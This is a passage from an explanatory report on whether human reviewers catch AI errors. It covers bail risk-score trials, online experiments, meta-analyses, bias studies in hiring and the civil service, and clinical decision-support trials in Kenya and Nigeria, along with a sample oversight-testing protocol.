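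Leaving out the unseen cases would bias the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to avoid this bias in trials that randomise access to the AI. The table shows an invented trial with 1,000 arrested people in each group.

| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 650 |
| Released and missed court | 100 | 80 |
| Released and came to court | 600 | 570 |
| Required to pay bail | 300 | 350 |

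Nobody knows how many of the people who had to pay bail would have come to court without it. But the groups were assigned at random, so each should contain about the same number of people who would come to court if released. With AI, the judge released 30 fewer people who came to court, so about 30 more must have faced bail needlessly. The judge also released 20 fewer people who missed court, so the AI added about 10 errors overall. It would still be worth using if a needless bail demand were less than two-thirds as bad as a missed court date.

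The method requires that the AI's recommendation affect people only through the judge's decision. If the judge told defendants that a computer had rated them high-risk, they might behave differently.

The AI alone is harder to judge, because when it would have released someone from whom the judge demanded bail, nobody knows how that person would have behaved if released. In the real trial, this happened in 89 of the 943 cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation. Each of the 89 could count for or against the AI, so the difference in error rates could lie anywhere within a range of about 19 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining the cases in which the judge had seen the recommendation with those in which the judge had not.

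The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the formula in every case would have led to substantially more needless bail demands and, when the aim was to predict violent crime, significantly more errors overall. These were interim results for one simple formula in one county, but they still show the value of comparing the judge alone, the judge with the formula, and the formula alone.

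### Unfair patterns and rare harms

A reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot detect some kinds of harm. If an AI wrongly refuses 10% of eligible claimants from one ethnic group and 5% from another, each refusal may look like an ordinary mistake. An evaluator would need the right answer for about 430 eligible people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A caseworker who handles ten such claims a week, split equally between the groups, would take more than a year and a half to see that many. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign responsibility for group fairness to people who examine data on many decisions over a longer period.

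Those people also have to choose a standard of fairness, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out. The office could aim to refuse both groups at the same rate, or to wrongly refuse eligible people at the same rate in both groups. If a larger share of one group qualifies, meeting one standard can violate the other. A reviewer's hit rate for unfair outputs will therefore depend on which standard the evaluator uses.

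The reviewers' own decisions need the same check. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes sentencing research in which age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. A judge may have a good reason for each departure and still depart more often in favour of one group.

Rare, severe harms are also hard to detect case by case. If an AI wrongly recommends closing one urgent child-protection case in 2,000, most caseworkers will never see the error. An agency can therefore have a high average hit rate without knowing how its staff would respond to such a case.

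### A protocol for a small organisation

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways of checking oversight. The first is a checklist that covers, for example, whether reviewers have been trained and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but an organisation can meet every item and still have reviewers who miss errors. The second is to test what reviewers catch, which is more informative but requires money and research skills. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by adding a test where the checklist gives no clear answer.

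A benefits office with 1,000 AI recommendations a month could run a modest test like this:

1. Managers, caseworkers and claimants agree in advance what counts as a wrong output, how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, and which results would lead to changes.
2. The software records every AI recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any override. If there are enough reviewers, the office randomly chooses some to start using the AI a few months after the others.
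3. Two experts who know neither the AI's output nor the reviewer's decision re-decide all 150 overrides and a random 300 of the 850 accepted outputs. Suppose 60 overrides were right and 14 of the 300 accepted outputs were wrong. That suggests about 40 missed errors among the 850, so the AI made about 100 errors and the reviewer caught 60% of them.
4. Over several months, the office adds about 100 seeded errors modelled on real ones and blocks them before they reach claimants.
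5. Every three months, someone outside the review team compares refusals, overrides and known errors across groups of claimants.
6. If the overrides do more harm than good, the office changes the training, the threshold or the kinds of cases that people review. If the experts find a severe error, it looks for similar cases at once.

Severe errors need their own sample-size calculation. If the rate of severe errors is *q*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *q*, the office must find no severe errors in about 3/*q* randomly chosen cases, the number at which this chance falls to 5%.

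| Rate of severe errors to rule out | Cases to check, with none found |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

The monthly sample of 300 accepted outputs is therefore just large enough to rule out a rate of 1 severe error in 100 accepted outputs, provided the experts find no severe errors in the sample. If they find one, the office needs 473 cases in total to rule out that rate.

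Most small organisations cannot check 3,000 cases, but they can combine two smaller tests. Suppose experts check 299 of the AI's outputs as they were before review and find no severe errors. Then probably fewer than 1% of outputs contain one. If reviewers also catch 80 of 100 severe seeded errors, they probably catch at least 71% of such errors in general. These results suggest that fewer than about 3 decisions in 1,000 contain a severe error after review, provided that real errors are no harder to spot than the seeded ones.

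## What do controlled experiments show about people checking AI?

Farah and Gita, the two invented reviewers, override the AI equally often, but one lowers accuracy and the other raises it. Experiments with real people have found both effects. On average, a person with an AI's advice makes better decisions than the person alone, but worse decisions than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

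### Members of the public with a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real US defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each would be arrested again or miss a court date. A randomly chosen group also saw the estimate from a risk-scoring tool, which Green and Chen had built to resemble those courts use.

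Each estimate scored 1 − (estimate − outcome)² points, where the outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. If the defendant kept to the terms, an estimate of 0% scored 1 point, 50% scored 0.75 points and 100% scored 0 points.

| | People alone | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Defendants wrongly rated likely to break the terms | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

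People did better with the score, but they lost part of its advantage by changing its estimates. Only 23.7% of those who saw the score did better than it on their 25 cases, while 64.1% did worse. Participants could not tell how accurate the score was, and those who were more confident in their own answers tended to do worse.

Participants also used the score differently for Black and white defendants. Green and Chen measured the score's influence as the fraction of the distance it moved people from the average unaided estimate toward the score. If the average estimate was 30% without the score and 40% with it, and the score was 50%, the influence was 0.5. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence averaged 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants also went above the score in 30% of cases with Black defendants and 22% of cases with white defendants.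 One likely reason is that they gave extra weight to previous arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and already counted in the score.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen then tested several ways of presenting a score. 1,156 people judged defendants, and 732 judged the risk that borrowers would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 cases. One of the study's six arms showed no score, and another showed the score alone. In a third, people made their own estimate, saw the score, and then revised their estimate. A fourth told people the true outcome after each case.

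| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score, with the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The last row is calculated from the share of defendants in the sample who broke the terms of release (32.3%) and the share of borrowers who defaulted (26%). A person who ignored every profile but knew roughly how common these outcomes were would have done better than the average participant who was given a plain score. So participants probably had difficulty partly because, like Farah, they didn't know how rare the bad outcome was.

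Learning the outcomes made people less accurate than seeing only the score did, although it should have helped with this. After the first case, many participants moved towards answers of 0% or 100%, apparently because each outcome was either yes or no. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score did not significantly improve accuracy either. In nine of the ten combinations of setting and presentation, people did not rely more on the score when it was more accurate.

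These experiments are good evidence that showing someone a score does not teach them when to distrust it. They are weaker evidence about judges, who have training, know more about each case and face the consequences of their decisions. Judges also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is different from estimating it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) warns that if officials behaved as the study's participants did, risk scores could shift public policy without democratic debate.

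### How often the pair beats the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems tested, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as most human reviewers do.

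To compare such different experiments, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In decision tasks scored by accuracy, it beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 results, or 44%.

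For an agency that already uses an AI, the comparison with the AI alone matters more. In the same 315 results, a person and an AI together beat the AI alone 165 times, or 52%. The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

| Results | Number | Pair compared with the better of the two | Pair compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.30 |
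| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +1.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +2.20 |

Chance could explain three of the gains: the 0.19 for creation tasks, and the 0.30 and 0.22 over the AI alone. In decision tasks, people chose among fixed options or gave a number, as a caseworker does with a benefit claim. In creation tasks, they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but few of the creation results involve anything like reviewing a public decision.

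Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the effect of relative skill. It used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. People alone recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy. With the AI they reached 69%, below the AI's own 73%, so their changes to its answers did more harm than good. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI. The AI was wrong about 27 birds in every 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors.

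Most of the experiments scored overall accuracy, so the meta-analysis also doesn't show how often people prevent rare but very harmful errors. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that preventing such errors can make it worth keeping people in a process even if the AI is more accurate on average.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore presents a meta-analysis that covers only generative AI and updates itself as new studies appear. AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

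The pattern was much the same. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20, which was still significant. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

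The shortfall was estimated from only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten included a measurement of the AI working alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on what the AI does by itself. The data extraction by AI agents seems fairly reliable. A model from another company re-checked 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes, though the researchers call for larger independent checks.

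### Professionals in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

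Researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide without AI, 474 to decide with a "fair" AI and 477 to decide with a "generic" one. Both AIs graded applicants on age, education, income and an interview score. The generic AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the professionals this, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

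The warning made no measurable difference to how closely people followed the advice. They followed neither AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. With either AI, most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice.

Although the professionals followed the fair and generic AIs at similar rates, their choices differed. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Human review did not remove the generic AI's bias, and it made the final choices less fair than the fair AI's.

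People may have treated the two AIs alike for several reasons. Their own preferences predicted their choices about equally strongly in all three arms. They were also paid for picking good performers, and the generic AI predicted performance better on the researchers' data (about 92% accuracy against 85%), so rejecting its advice for the sake of fairness could cost them money. Finally, nobody told them how earlier choices had turned out, so they couldn't learn when to trust either AI.

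Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion (reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is good) rather than automation bias. The low rate at which people followed the AI supports this. The researchers also say that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. Those preferences mattered just as much when people had no AI, so this doesn't mean that the AI strengthened them.

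The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They did not want to challenge company guidelines. They thought they could judge an applicant's softer qualities better than an AI could, and doubted that it could grade an interview. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers are too few to establish how common these views are, but the interviews suggest that a reviewer may notice discrimination and still not see stopping it as part of the job.

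EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for people choosing between two strangers based on six facts and a grade, but a recruiter who meets applicants and whose company audits its hiring might behave differently.

### Civil servants and stereotypes

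A reviewer can follow advice at a reasonable rate overall and still follow it unfairly. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied this problem in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They call it selective adherence, meaning that people accept advice about someone more readily when it fits a stereotype about that person's group.

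The first experiment, with 605 participants, tested for automation bias by presenting the same prediction as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm. The second, with 904 participants, found the same, and also found selective adherence: people followed the advice more often when it matched a stereotype. This pattern did not differ significantly between algorithmic and expert advice, so the bias affected how people used advice in general.

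The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal, so it cannot separate the scandal's effect from that of training or professional norms. The evidence for selective adherence came from participants who were not civil servants, so these experiments do not show that civil servants follow AI selectively.

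### Judges with a risk score

The Dane County bail trial, described earlier, studied a judge's decisions in real cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and co-authors, was the first analysis of the trial and found that the risk score had little overall effect on them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues later published counts that show how this could happen even though the judge agreed with the formula somewhat more often after seeing it.

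| | Judge without the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge with the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Released someone when the formula recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Demanded bail when the formula recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions moved closer to the formula's recommendations, becoming stricter for some people and more lenient for others. These changes nearly cancelled out, so an official who looked only at the share of people who had to pay bail would have concluded that the recommendations had no effect.

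Seeing the formula's recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate either, and the formula alone tended to do worse than the judge. The judge therefore appears to have been better than the formula, unlike the participants in Green and Chen's experiments. The formula was harsher in about 70% of the cases where the two disagreed. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with a large language model available in 2024 gave worse results.

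Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that judges often disregard risk scores. Kentucky required the scores in all pretrial decisions from 2011. According to a study that Green and Chen summarise, the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its earlier level. *Man and machine* concludes from the wider research that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

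A small average effect can hide large differences between judges. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined these differences in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges release more people than others. The study, which was not a randomised trial, used these two facts to estimate what would have happened if detained defendants had been released.

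In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

These results do not contradict those from Dane County, because the two studies examined different judges and algorithms. They also measured different things: Angelova, Dobbie and Yang assessed the quality of overrides, while the Dane County analysis compared the judge's decisions with the formula's across all cases. Together, the studies are a good reason not to generalise from one court to another.

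### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from how good the reviewer is compared with the AI. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI tool is right in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%. If each case is a yes-or-no question and the doctors and the tool make mistakes independently, they will disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases. The tool will be right in 180 of these and the doctors in 80. Doctors who override the tool every time they disagree with it will therefore lower accuracy from 90% to 80%.

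The doctor can still help by recognising the 80 of the 260 disagreements in which the tool is wrong, but that requires some sign of error beyond the disagreement itself. If the accuracies were reversed, the doctor would be right in 180 of the 260 disagreements and could do well by trusting their own judgement. This fits the gains that Vaccaro and colleagues found when people alone did better than the AI alone.

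Information that the AI lacks can give even a less accurate reviewer such a sign. The experiments with members of the public gave participants almost no such information. Green and Chen's participants saw the facts used to calculate the score, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they could add little except a different weighting of the same facts. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment also saw only facts that the generic AI had. These designs make it easy to compare people with an AI, but they may underestimate reviewers with local knowledge, such as ARMMAN's health workers.

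Judges do have information that the algorithm lacks. The formula in Dane County used only age and criminal history, while a judge might learn at the hearing that someone has a steady job or nowhere to live. But extra information is not always useful. The less successful judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study also knew things that the algorithm did not, and many of their overrides were no better than chance.

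Reviewers' incentives affect how they use what they know. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, while a needless demand for bail rarely makes the news. Even a judge who believes the score is accurate may therefore have reason to be stricter than it suggests. Adding a recommended decision to the predicted level of risk could protect the judge from some of the blame if a release goes badly. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* describes how the economist Alex Albright studied this possibility in Kentucky, where risk predictions were in use before the state added recommendations.

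Whether reviewers can improve depends on the feedback they get. In the bird and hotel tasks, a researcher could show participants the right answer immediately. In court, the selective labels problem means that judges see the mistakes they make by being lenient but not those they make by being strict, so with experience they could become more cautious without becoming more accurate. Green and Chen's participants got complete feedback, but one case at a time, which can also mislead. If a reviewer estimates a 30% risk and the person then misses court, the estimate may still be right. The reviewer could find out only by checking whether, across many such estimates, about 30% of the people missed court.

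## Do clinicians catch harmful AI advice?

Unlike in most of the experiments above, the AI checks the person's work first at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. A clinical officer, who has three years of medical training but is not a doctor, examines the patient and types up notes. AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, reads the notes and looks for mistakes. The officer has to judge the AI's criticism before deciding what to do.

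*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool sends everything written so far to the model each time the officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. The model responds in about three seconds with one of three colours. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

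Penda first tried running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

This arrangement fails when the officer rejects a good warning, when the officer accepts a bad warning and makes a sound plan worse, or when the AI shows a green tick beside a plan that is wrong.

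### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors were still very common, and the published figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57% of visits without it.

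During the first month, the tool made little difference to treatment because the officers who could see its alerts mostly didn't act on them. Penda could tell because it also ran the AI in shadow mode for officers without access, recording alerts that nobody saw. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers and told each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

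The officers also seemed to learn, since the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool. But relying on such a tool for a long time could weaken clinical skills.

Penda's coaching shows that managers can get staff to act on an AI's advice, but an officer can clear a red alert by following advice that is wrong. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The panel's ratings show how reliable the colours were.

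| Final alert for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Even for treatment, a third of the visits that ended in green contained an error, and a third of those that ended in red did not. A manager who ranks officers by unresolved red alerts therefore rewards agreement with a useful but unreliable checker.

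There are other reasons for caution. The doctors on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Officers with the tool also wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

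Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One of the patients who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. Penda's reviewers did not find that the AI's advice had created a new risk in any of the 12 cases. But staff usually file such reports after something has visibly gone wrong, so the reports are a poor way to find bad advice that did no obvious damage.

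### When the advice itself was harmful

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors checked 1,469 records from July to September 2024 for harmful AI advice. Clinical officers were then using an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when they clicked a button. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%). The officers appeared to adopt the harmful advice in 67 of these cases, fully in 25 and partly in 42, and kept it out of the final notes in the other 48 (42%).

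The tool also prevented harm. The panel found a safety problem in 547 of the officers' original notes. After reading the AI's advice, the officers removed the risk completely in 67 cases and partly in 51, or 118 in all. In 362 cases, they kept to a risky plan despite the AI's helpful advice.

Agweyu and colleagues point out that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This gap may partly reflect a reluctance to revise their notes rather than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the cases rated as major safety concerns again, they found that most involved omissions. For example, the AI had endorsed a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. Officers could "adopt" such advice by leaving their notes alone, as they did in 62% of all the visits reviewed, but they had to change something to adopt helpful advice.

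However, this explanation is not very reassuring about oversight. An officer who has made a mistake is unlikely to notice that the AI has missed it too, so oversight helps only when the officer and the AI make different mistakes.

Local knowledge made some errors easy to spot. The model expanded "FGC", which the officers use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In other cases, it recommended tests or medicines that the clinics did not have. Officers in a parallel study said such advice made them lose confidence in the tool, which may help explain why they also ignored so much good advice.

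The count of harmful advice is uncertain. The panel rated 37 cases as major safety concerns, and one doctor was responsible for 10 of them. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

### The randomised trial

Neither study could establish whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) tested this in a trial. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the newer version of AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

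Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But in the trial's main estimate, which adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The reversal probably occurred because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics with many patients in the AI group, perhaps because their patients are sicker, that group can have a higher overall failure rate even if the tool helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

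| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 35 of 1,400 (2.5%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse when the clinics are combined. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's own result was very uncertain. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

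### Better notes, similar outcomes

The officers' notes did improve. When doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for diagnoses and treatment plans were about 1.7 times as high for officers with the AI. But the trial found no improvement in several practices, including the correct use of antibiotics, the prescribing of malaria drugs, and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

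Better decisions may have had little room to change outcomes, because about 98% of patients in the group without AI had no treatment failure. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says that much of primary care deals with common conditions, some of which clear up by themselves. Hospital admissions and deaths matter more but are rare, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Detecting a modest difference in them could take more than 100,000 patients.

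Outcomes that depend on what patients do next can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who got the medicines they expected felt that the clinic had met their needs. If an AI's advice leads an officer not to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, care could improve even though the dissatisfied patient goes to another clinic.

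It is also possible that the AI improved the written notes more than the care. The trial cannot show whether this happened, because the doctors who rated the notes had not examined the patients.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's best evidence on oversight comes from a separate review of 1,000 red alerts. The expert panel rated the AI's advice, recorded whether the officer had followed it, and judged whether the officer's decision to follow it or not was justified. Agweyu and colleagues present the results as a flow chart, which gives these counts:

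| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The advice was safe in 918 cases and unsafe to some degree in 42. Officers completely rejected 17 (40%) of the 42 unsafe recommendations. This is close to the 42% in the safety review, although that review used a different version of the tool, a different panel and a different way of choosing cases. With only 42 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 56%.

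The officers had some ability to recognise unsafe advice, since they rejected only 22% of the safe recommendations. But they followed unsafe advice in full about as often as safe advice (21% against 20%), and more than half of the unsafe advice still influenced what they did.

The panel considered 716 of the officers' decisions (71.6%) unjustified. In 487 of these, the officer followed part of the AI's advice. In another 214 the officer rejected all of it, and in only 15 the officer followed it in full. The panel's main complaint was therefore that officers did too little of what the AI recommended. Some officers probably had good but unrecorded reasons, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

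If Penda had required officers to follow every red alert, they would have followed all 42 unsafe recommendations, including the 17 they stopped, but also the 206 safe ones they rejected. Leaving aside the advice they followed in part, the break-even formula described earlier implies that their review was worthwhile only if following an unsafe recommendation is, on average, more than 12 times as harmful as rejecting a safe one. This is possible, since one dangerous prescription can do far more damage than a dozen missing blood pressure readings. The panel's ratings do not show how much harm each decision would have caused, so we cannot tell from them whether the officers' review did more good than harm.

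The 1,000 alerts also don't include cases in which the AI gave a green tick to a bad plan. An officer who handled every red alert perfectly would still miss those errors.

### A second opinion in Nigeria

Reading notes may give a misleading picture of care, so a doctor can examine the same patient instead. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. It involved 660 patients and 21 community health workers, who have less clinical training than doctors but often run public clinics by themselves.

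A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. Neither version took effect. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the patient independently, then rated both versions without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, so they could check some decisions against laboratory results.

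The health workers liked the feedback. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, said the AI had helped them give better care in 95% of cases, and reported an AI error in only 0.5%.

The doctors who had examined the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. The AI's feedback reduced that share by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine or instruction, but they included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

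Academic doctors who only read the notes were much more positive. In a specially selected group of 59 patients, they found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The clinic doctors, rating plans for the same patients, found a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. But the clinic doctors had met the patients and may have known that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work.

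The laboratory results are harder to dispute. After reading the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one (about 4%) was positive, compared with 11% when the researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. In the remaining case, the AI had correctly advised making sure the malaria test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker wrongly removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

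Abaluck and colleagues also examined how well the health workers filtered the advice. The AI made nearly four suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the clinic doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The published counts imply that health workers barely filtered the suggestions, following 37% of those that moved towards the doctor's plan and 34% of those that moved away from it.

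This test was less realistic than Penda's in one respect. The health workers knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, so they may have looked at the advice less critically than they would have with a real prescription. Two other limitations are that the doctor's plan is an imperfect standard and that another language model classified the suggestions. But in both tests, clinicians were only slightly better than chance at separating good advice from bad.

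### When the AI is the better diagnostician

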